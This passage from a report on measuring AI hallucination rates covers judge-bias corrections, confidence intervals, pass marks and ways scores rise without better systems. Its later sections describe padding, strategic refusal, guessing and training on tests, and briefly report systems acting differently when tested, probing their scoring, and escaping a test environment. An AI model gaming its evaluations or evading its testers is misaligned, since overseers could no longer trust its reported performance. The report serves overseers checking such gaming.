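A supplier whose scores fall needs to know whether the software got worse or the judge got stricter. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of outputs with human labels, called anchors, and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

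In Li's simulations, the supplier re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five new outputs. The method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. Detection typically took about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors re-scored a quarter as often, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset.

An ordinary statistical test has a small chance of a false alarm each time the supplier runs it, so constant checking makes a false alarm increasingly likely. In Li's simulations with chatbot answers, such a test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's test limits the total chance of a false alarm to 10%, however often the supplier checks.

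Once the judge changes, its old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply. The supplier can measure the new values without paying for new labels by running the new judge on the outputs people have already checked.

### Combining the judge with human checks

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set. The difference between the judge and the people on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias:

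corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the supplier's judge flags 12% of 10,000 notes. Doctors check a random sample of another 400 notes from the same clinics and find hallucinations in 40, or 10%. The judge flags 56 of the 400, or 14%, including 32 of the 40 with hallucinations. Its rate on the sample is 4 percentage points higher than the doctors' rate, so subtracting 4 points from 12% gives a corrected rate of 8%.

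Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with the Rogan-Gladen correction and with a refinement called PPI++. PPI++ starts from the people's rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the judge's two rates:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

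The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the people's. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. For the 400 notes, the best weight is about 0.53. The table shows each method's result on the same invented data.

| Method | Estimated hallucination rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | ±0.6 points |
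| Doctors alone | 10.0% | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 7.3% | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0% | ±2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 8.9% | ±2.3 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin, but that margin ignores the judge's bias. PPI++ has the smallest margin of the methods that deal with bias, and the doctors would have to check about 650 notes to match it on their own. PPI++ therefore reduces the doctors' work, but only modestly given that the judge scored 10,000 notes.

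Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and the order of the margins in the table is consistent with this. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it works better when hallucinations are more common in the labelled sample than in the large set. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the supplier asks doctors to label a difficult sample in which half the notes are hallucinated. The judge flags 42.5% of that sample, 7.5 points below the true rate. In the large set, drawn from ordinary use, 5% of notes are hallucinated and the judge flags 8.75%. Prediction-powered inference would add 7.5 points to that figure and report about 16%.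 The Rogan-Gladen correction would correctly report 5% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets.

If the supplier can label a random sample of ordinary notes, PPI++ is the better choice. If it has only an older or deliberately difficult sample, the Rogan-Gladen correction is safer, but the supplier has to show that the judge's error rates on that sample also apply to current, ordinary notes. Neither method suits a supplier that chooses which outputs to label after seeing earlier results, unless the method has been adapted for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops such an adaptation for ranking models.

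With a weak judge, the supplier may get a better estimate by spending its whole budget on human checks. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than human checks alone, assuming the judge can score an unlimited number of outputs. In the most favourable case, when half the outputs are hallucinated, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. The threshold rises to 93% for a true rate of 10%, and to 98% for a rate of 2%, the authority's limit. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

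Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting whether a rate is corrected and by which method, how many human labels the correction used, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval. Fiedler also recommends explaining which sources of error the final interval covers. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result.

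### Whether a biased judge can still rank systems

A supplier could argue that the judge's bias does not matter if a buyer only wants to know which of two products hallucinates less. This is correct if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both products. The false alarms then cancel, leaving:

observed difference = J × true difference

With FaithJudge's J of 0.68, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.8 points. The better product would still rank higher, provided the sample is large enough to detect the smaller difference.

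Rankings of real models give this argument some support. Bao and colleagues found that Vectara's leaderboard ranked ten models in broadly the same order as human labels did. Tamber and colleagues later made a similar comparison, counting every kind of hallucination, and found that the leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order to the human labels, while FaithJudge did so for only 6.

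An automated judge can rank products in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose Product A hallucinates in 10% of notes and Product B in 12%. The judge flags 80% of the notes that contain hallucinations for both products, but it also wrongly flags 5% of A's clean notes and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A writes in an unusual style. The judge would report hallucination rates of 12.5% for A and 11.4% for B, making B appear more accurate than A.

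Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions with known correct answers, so the models' true accuracy was known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the marks from one judge, Mistral Large, made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate. That judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

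Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity made the result worse. Gemma then appeared to be 33 points less accurate (95% interval: 19 to 49 points), although it was actually more accurate. When Fiedler measured the judge's errors separately for each model, the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

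Small score differences are risky to rely on even when the judge seems to treat both models alike. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's J between them. The judge, Mistral Large, still scored Gemma 4.6 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of hallucination rates. Vectara's detector gave o1 a higher rate than GPT-4o, 2.4% against 1.5%, but all three pairs of language model judges gave o1 the lower rate. A buyer comparing two products with rates this close needs human labels for both.

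Even a correct ranking would not be enough for the health authority, because the product with the lowest hallucination rate on the market could still exceed the authority's 2% limit.

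## Sampling error, rare failures and pass marks

Even if the supplier's judge never made a mistake, the reported hallucination rate would only be an estimate, because the supplier tests some notes and clinics will use others. The sampling error depends mainly on how many notes the supplier checked, how many failed, and whether the failures were independent.

### How many digits a sample supports

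The most common formula for a 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of outputs. If evaluators took many samples, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. But the formula works badly when failures are rare. For 2 failures in 1,000 outputs, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 0.5%. For no failures, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the product can never fail.

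The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. According to *Confidence intervals*, in NIST's statistics handbook, the method works well for almost any sample size and rate, and its lower limit cannot be negative.

On Vectara's old leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, or about 7 failures in 1,000 summaries. The Wilson interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 1.4%, so the sample is too small to support the digit after the decimal point. Finix ranked higher with 0.6%, but its interval is almost the same, 0.3% to 1.3%.

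The best rate on Vectara's newer set of about 7,700 articles was 3.3%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. This narrow margin does not account for the detector's errors. If the detector caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 2% of clean summaries, the true rate would be about 1.7%, far below the interval's lower end of 2.9%.

The table shows how much the supplier could learn about a rate of 1.4% from samples of different sizes, if errors in different sentences were independent.

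| Sentences checked | Hallucinations found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 0.7% to 2.9% |
| 5,000 | 70 | 1.1% to 1.8% |
| 50,000 | 700 | 1.3% to 1.5% |
| 500,000 | 7,000 | 1.37% to 1.43% |

Ten times as many sentences make the interval only about a third as wide. To distinguish 1.4% from 1.3% and 1.5%, the supplier needs a margin of error of 0.05 percentage points, which requires a sample of about 212,000 sentences.

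McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend judging a margin of error relative to the rate. A margin of 0.4 percentage points is about an eighth of a 3.3% rate, but it would be more than half of a 0.7% rate.

*Position* (2025) argues against using the common formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a 20-question test in which models spell out words using a separate software tool for each letter. If a model answered all 20 correctly, the common formula would give 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

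A buyer comparing two products can reduce the margin of error by testing both on the same cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference on each question, then the margin of error for the average difference. If two models tend to fail the same questions, much of the variation cancels out. In Miller's invented example, a lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.2 to 3.8), but a deficit of 3.1 points on 164 programming questions could be.

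### Rare failures

If a supplier checks some notes and finds no severe errors, the true rate may still be above zero. When each note has a probability p of containing a severe error, the probability that n notes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

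upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 300 operations without a death, for example, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

To support Pieces Technologies' claim of less than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000, checkers would need to review about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need to review about 474,000 in total, and if they found two, about 630,000. Physicians at Davis typically took 38 seconds to complete an assessment form. At that speed, one person would need about 3,200 hours to check 300,000 outputs. The company had enough outputs to check, since it had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce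 Healthcare.

Reviewers who miss errors increase the number further:

outputs needed ≈ 3 ÷ (share of severe errors that reviewers catch × claimed rate)

Reviewers who catch 80% of severe errors need to check 375,000 outputs without finding one, and those who catch half need to check 600,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a medical study reports none.

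The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. Drug regulators use it to classify the frequency of side effects that patients reported later but nobody had in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects seem more common than they are. With 3,000 trial patients, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

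Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should use all the information they have, not just the latest sample. Suppose a supplier checked 200,000 outputs from an earlier version and found no severe errors. If the new version is equally reliable, another 100,000 outputs without one would bring the total to 300,000 and support the claim. This could save a lot of work, but the supplier would have to show that the versions are comparable, and a health authority should see the result with and without the older data.

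### Several claims from one answer

Ten claims from one answer do not give as much information as ten claims from ten answers, because one mix-up can cause several errors in the same answer. Statisticians call this clustering, and measure its effect on the variance with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of claims per answer, and r is the correlation between failures in the same answer. If r is 0, the claims are independent and the design effect is 1. With ten claims per answer, an r of 1 means that all ten are right or wrong together and count as one observation. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the ten claims give about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

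The supplier's 5,000 sentences might come from 200 notes of 25 sentences each. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and the sample would be equivalent to about 1,470 independent sentences. The interval around 1.4% would widen from 1.1%–1.8% to about 0.9%–2.1%, which includes the authority's limit of 2%.

Miller measured the effect on three tests for language models. It was largest on DROP, which has several questions about each passage. The correct standard error (the basis for the margin) was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

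Without knowing r in advance, evaluators can calculate each note's total error and base the margin on how much those totals vary between notes. They need to record which note each sentence came from, and should report the number of notes as well as the number of sentences.

### Repeated runs and different settings

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models.

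*Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark as having two levels of variation. Each question has its own probability of a correct answer, and each run produces one answer with that probability. If an evaluator asks each of n questions K times, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score is:

variance = (variation between questions + variation between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Repeating the questions reduces only the variance that comes from differences between runs. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repetition can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so an evaluator who needs a larger reduction has to add new questions.

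An evaluator might instead lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this unless the model will also run at that temperature in use. At a temperature of zero, a model that previously answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, while one that answered correctly 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this change raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, although the model itself has not improved.

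Researchers at Princeton tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, giving the models each task five times. The university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that models acting as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make them fail. If a supplier tests only one wording of each instruction, its margin of error does not cover the effect of rewording.

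An average also doesn't show which cases fail. Two note-writing products could both have errors in 2% of notes, but one might always fail on consultations about kidney disease while the other fails unpredictably. Running each product several times on the same consultations would show this difference. A clinic could avoid using the first product for kidney patients, but with the second, doctors would have to check every note equally carefully.

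### The fixed benchmark and the wider set of questions

Repeated runs are especially useful if the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models, NIST AI 800-3, calls performance on these fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

By running a model enough times on the same questions, an evaluator can measure its accuracy on them (benchmark accuracy) almost exactly. Its accuracy on questions of that kind in general (generalized accuracy) remains uncertain, because another set might have been easier or harder. A hospital whose contract specifies 500 test consultations needs benchmark accuracy to check compliance. A health authority needs generalized accuracy because its clinics will see new patients.

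NIST's researchers evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of different tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

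The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a correct answer and the probability of a wrong one. The method treats the question difficulties as a random sample from a wider range, so it can estimate how a model would do on other questions from that range.

NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, compares mixed models with simpler methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave scores similar to those from ordinary averages, but with narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the common formula gave intervals that were too wide because it included uncertainty about the choice of questions. An evaluator can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty by using a formula meant for a different purpose.

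Mixed-effects models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of penguins and a task about logical arguments. They answered each question more consistently on the penguin task, but their results varied more between questions than on the logic task. An evaluator would gain more from new questions on the penguin task, and more from repeated runs on the logic task.

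The analysis found that question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond poorly predicted how hard the questions were for the language models. If a supplier labels half its test consultations "complex", those consultations may therefore not be hard for the software.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as assumptions about the shape of the difficulty distribution. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them. An overseer who receives such an interval would need to know the assumptions and whether the supplier checked them.

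### A pass mark of 900 out of 1,000

A provider that tests the minimum sample of 1,000 outputs needs 900 acceptable ones to meet the Standardization Administration of China's 90% mark. The table shows how often systems would pass this test if the outputs were independent and the judge made no mistakes. The last column uses a stricter mark of 916.

| True share of acceptable outputs | Passes at 900, one try | Passes at 900 within three tries | Passes at 916, one try |
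|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 43% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 89% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 99.8% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

A system at 89% should fail but passes about one time in six, and a system at 91% should pass but fails about 12% of the time. Clustering makes such mistakes more common. With a design effect of 2, the system at 89% would pass about 25% of the time.

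Retries favour the supplier. If a system has a 17% chance of passing each independent test, its chance of passing at least one of three is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. An overseer can remove this advantage by counting every attempt. If the supplier had to combine the results of all three tests and reach 2,700 out of 3,000, the system at 89% would pass only about 4% of the time. The supplier would have to report its failed attempts, and the overseer would need a way to find any it left out.

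The table does not show what share of approved systems is below 90%. That share also depends on which systems suppliers submit, as Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) explain in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*. If half the submitted systems are at 89% and half at 91%, about 16% of those that reach the pass mark of 900 are below the required 90%. If nine in ten are at 89%, the share rises to about 63% with the same test.

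### Guard bands and who bears the errors

The pass mark of 916 acceptable outputs out of 1,000 comes from a lower confidence bound. The overseer requires the bottom of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval, rather than the observed share, to be at least 90%. The 1.6 percentage points between the required 90% and the 91.6% pass mark are a guard band.

When checking whether products meet a specification, measurement specialists have long set the pass mark stricter than the specified limit by a margin called a guard band. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes a common guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. For 1,000 outputs and a limit of 90%, this would set the pass mark at 919. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that an accepted product fails the specification is at most 2.3%.

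OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. If a health authority wrongly approves note-writing software, patients and doctors bear the consequences. If it wrongly rejects the software, the supplier loses sales, and clinics may lose a useful product. Without a guard band, the two sides share the risk. Raising the pass mark from 900 to 916 protects patients, but a system at 91% then fails 73% of the time instead of 12%.

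A larger sample reduces both risks. With 10,000 outputs, the same lower-bound rule requires 9,050 acceptable ones, or 90.5%. The system at 91% would pass about 96% of the time, while the system at 89% would almost never pass. A supplier with a good product therefore has a strong reason to pay for more testing. The supplier would gain less from more testing under a fixed mark of 90%, because the system at 91% already passes 88% of the time with 1,000 outputs.

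An agency that wants to punish a supplier should put the guard band on the other side of the limit. In OIML's example, police measure drivers' speeds with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the limit is 100 km/h, they can be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding only if the reading is about 107 km/h or higher. In NIST's handbook, an inspector finds 13% of 200 items defective when the limit is 10%. The lower bound is 9.6%, so the sample does not establish that the true share exceeds the limit.

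For the test with 1,000 outputs, a one-sided 95% interval would show that a system was below 90% only if 884 or fewer outputs were acceptable. Results from 885 to 915 would neither justify approval nor show a breach. The overseer should decide before the test how to handle such a result. It could, for example, require a larger sample that includes the original outputs.

The OIML guide assumes that whoever made the measurement has already corrected for known systematic errors. A guard band based only on sample size does not protect against a lenient judge. If a judge missed 30% of unacceptable outputs and rejected no acceptable ones, a system with 88% acceptable outputs would appear to have 91.6%, and would pass even the stricter mark of 916 about half the time.

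## How scores can be raised without better systems

Margins of error and guard bands are calculated as if a supplier tests its software once and reports the result. But a supplier can lower its reported hallucination rate by having the software write less, by reporting the best of many tests, or by training the software on the test questions. Some suppliers do this without meaning to mislead anyone.

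### Answering less

A system makes fewer mistakes if it attempts fewer hard cases. Vectara's hallucination rate excludes refusals, so Vectara limited its chart of the 25 best models to those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. This limit reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If a model hallucinates on 100 of 1,000 articles and is then changed to refuse 50 of those 100, it still meets the 95% threshold, and its rate falls from 10% to 5.3%.

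Those 50 refusals may be a real improvement, since a reader is often better off with no summary than with a false one. But a system can also lower some scores by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Model A in the earlier example had a hallucination rate of 59% under Artificial Analysis' formula. If it had also declined 50 of the 700 questions it answered correctly, its rate would have fallen to 177 ÷ 350, or 51%, with the same 177 wrong answers. The firm's Net Score would have worsened, falling from 52.3 to 47.3.

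An overseer can check whether the share of declined cases rises from one version to the next. The overseer can also count how many of the declined cases the system gets right when told to answer them. If it gets most of them right, the refusals improved the score but made the system less useful.

### Writing less, or padding with safe claims

A supplier that reports the share of notes with an error can lower that share by making the notes shorter. In the earlier calculation for clinical notes, cutting a note from 30 sentences to 15 would lower its chance of containing an error from about 36% to 20%, even though the sentences are no more accurate. The shorter notes may also leave out symptoms. An overseer should therefore check the average length and the omission rate alongside the hallucination rate.

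If the supplier reports the share of false claims, it can improve the figure by making the notes longer. A note with 2 false claims out of 20 has a hallucination rate of 10%. Adding 20 safe claims, such as "The patient attended an appointment", halves the rate to 5% without removing either error.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how far such padding can raise FActScore, which measures claim precision. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. They also developed a filter, Core, that removes such claims before the software checks the rest.

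| Biographies by Mistral-7B | Claim precision | Claim precision with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mostly trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mostly repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% after the researchers trained it to write trivial claims. With Core, its score was below 1%.

Core drops claims that follow from a list of statements true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". When one of the remaining claims implies another, Core keeps at most one of the two. It favours claims that would be unlikely for a typical subject, which it treats as more informative.

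In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the correct claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals, but never when Core was used.

Jiang and colleagues warn that Core cannot stop every form of manipulation, and that it depends on other models to decide whether one claim implies another. Core also changes the scores of text that was not written to manipulate them. On a similar measure, the score for Mistral-7B's ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so results with and without the filter are not comparable. A filter could also discard claims that matter, such as "no known allergies", which is true of many patients but which a doctor needs to see in the note.

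A rise in claims per note is a warning sign, and reading a few notes should show whether the added claims are useful.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Other scores improve when a system guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models still hallucinate. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by such scores therefore favour models that guess.

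A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a system has a probability *p* of being right and loses *L* points when it is wrong, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Declining scores 0, so answering pays only if this expression is greater than 0, which means:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

To make answering pay only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, the evaluator sets L ÷ (1 + L) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

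L = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a misprint.)

A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
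|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and was slightly more accurate, 21.8% against 20.2%. Only about one in ten of its additional answers was correct, so it had mostly been right to decline those questions.

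The researchers tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy fell. Gemini 3 Pro's dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same model's score rose from 43 to 52.

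Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a system can factor it in before guessing. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Few of the best-known tests penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give it fewer points than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' Net Score and a score in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 both deduct 1 point for a wrong answer, but a system that is 51% sure of a drug dose would still raise its expected score by answering.

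Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. According to Raschka, who tracks the index, version 5.0 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. Blind guessing does not raise a model's score under these weights, but the confidence at which answering does raise it depends on the model. In the earlier example, Model B would gain by answering only if its confidence was at least 71%, while the less knowledgeable Model C would need only 48%.

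An overseer can detect guessing by asking for the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, and for scores under several penalties for wrong answers. A system that does well when a test states the penalty could still guess in a clinic, because real users rarely say how sure they want it to be.

### Reporting the best of many results

A supplier that runs many tests and reports only the best result will usually overstate how well its system performs, even if every test was fair.

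Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. Each has a 97.72% chance of scoring less than two standard errors above its true value. The chance that all 27 do so is:

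0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.54

With 27 variants, there is a 46% chance that at least one scores more than two standard errors too high. On average, the highest-scoring one is 2.0 standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice, under different names, to see how much chance affects scores. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% margins. The best of 27 identical entries would then score about 22 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

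Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They did not know the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer may select a better model. Its score will still tend to be too high, because a variant that scores well by chance is more likely to be chosen.

The health authority could face the same problem. Suppose note-writing software has a true hallucination rate of 2.4% of sentences, and each test covers 5,000 independent sentences. A single test would show a rate below the authority's 2% limit about 3% of the time, and the best of 27 tests would do so about half the time.

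A supplier can get 27 results by combining three versions of its software, three judges and three sets of consultations. The choice of judge can affect the score more than chance does. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, changing the judge more than doubled one model's hallucination rate. A developer may try several judges for good reasons and remember only the most flattering result.

When a supplier reports a rate just below the limit, an overseer has reason to ask how many tests it ran. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result and cap the number of variants each company can test at once, for example at three. An overseer can also choose one version and one judge, then require a single test on new cases, because the lucky part of the earlier score is unlikely to recur.

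### Training on the test or on the judge

A language model may learn test questions by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text and many tests are public online. Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, whose results closely track Chatbot Arena's. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models made only limited gains on other tasks.

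Training can also teach a model to exploit an automated judge's errors. Kalai and colleagues note that these judges sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A developer who trained a model to score well with such a judge could end up making its answers longer without improving them.

Using the judge as a filter has a similar effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain hallucinations. The supplier's judge detects 80 of them, and software corrects those 80 before doctors see them. The true rate falls from 10% to 2%. But if the supplier measures the result with the same judge, the judge misses the remaining 20 again and the supplier reports 0%. Vectara sells both a hallucination detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so a supplier could easily set this up. The overseer should have doctors or a different judge check the notes after correction.

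Standards can encourage developers to train on test questions. The Standardization Administration of China, whose standard sets the 90% pass mark, suggests that providers build a bank of questions that can make their model produce risky content, use it to improve the model, and test the model again. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but the compliance score becomes misleading if the provider draws the test from questions it has already used for training.

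A model might give acceptable answers to 98% of the questions it trained on but only 80% of new ones. If 60% of the questions in the compliance test were in its training data, it would score 90.8% and pass. Monthly updates to the question bank help only if enough of the test questions are new to the model.

A gap between a model's scores on old and new questions suggests that its score rose without the model improving. An overseer could write 200 questions of its own, covering the same risks at similar difficulty, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. The model in the example would score about 80% on the new questions.

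### Systems that respond to being tested

Some systems may behave more carefully when they can tell they are being tested. Others may try to find out how they are scored. By late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, there were reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Text in an output can also sway an automated judge without making the output more accurate.

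An overseer can compare test results with human checks of the system's output in ordinary use, and look for signs that the system tried to access the scoring software or the answers. If a system hallucinates much less in tests than on similar cases in clinics, its test score is not good evidence of how it behaves in use.

### When aiming at a score helps

A supplier can lower its hallucination rate without gaming the test. For example, training its software to recognise unclear speech may improve both the score and the notes. Measurements the supplier did not target, such as doctors' checks of new notes or the number of omissions, show whether the notes improved or only the score did.

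A well-designed score can also guide training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, encourages guessing and can make models hallucinate more on other kinds of questions. In the paper's method, the model states its confidence with each answer, and a Brier score is subtracted from the reward for being correct. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 0.01 if it stated 10%.

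If a model has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q*, the expected cost is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration.

Developers aiming for accuracy would have rejected the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, while those aiming for a score that penalizes wrong answers would have adopted it and reduced wrong answers. Even a well-designed score can be misleading if developers exploit gaps in it, so the overseer needs some measurements that developers do not train on.

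### Hidden and rotating tests

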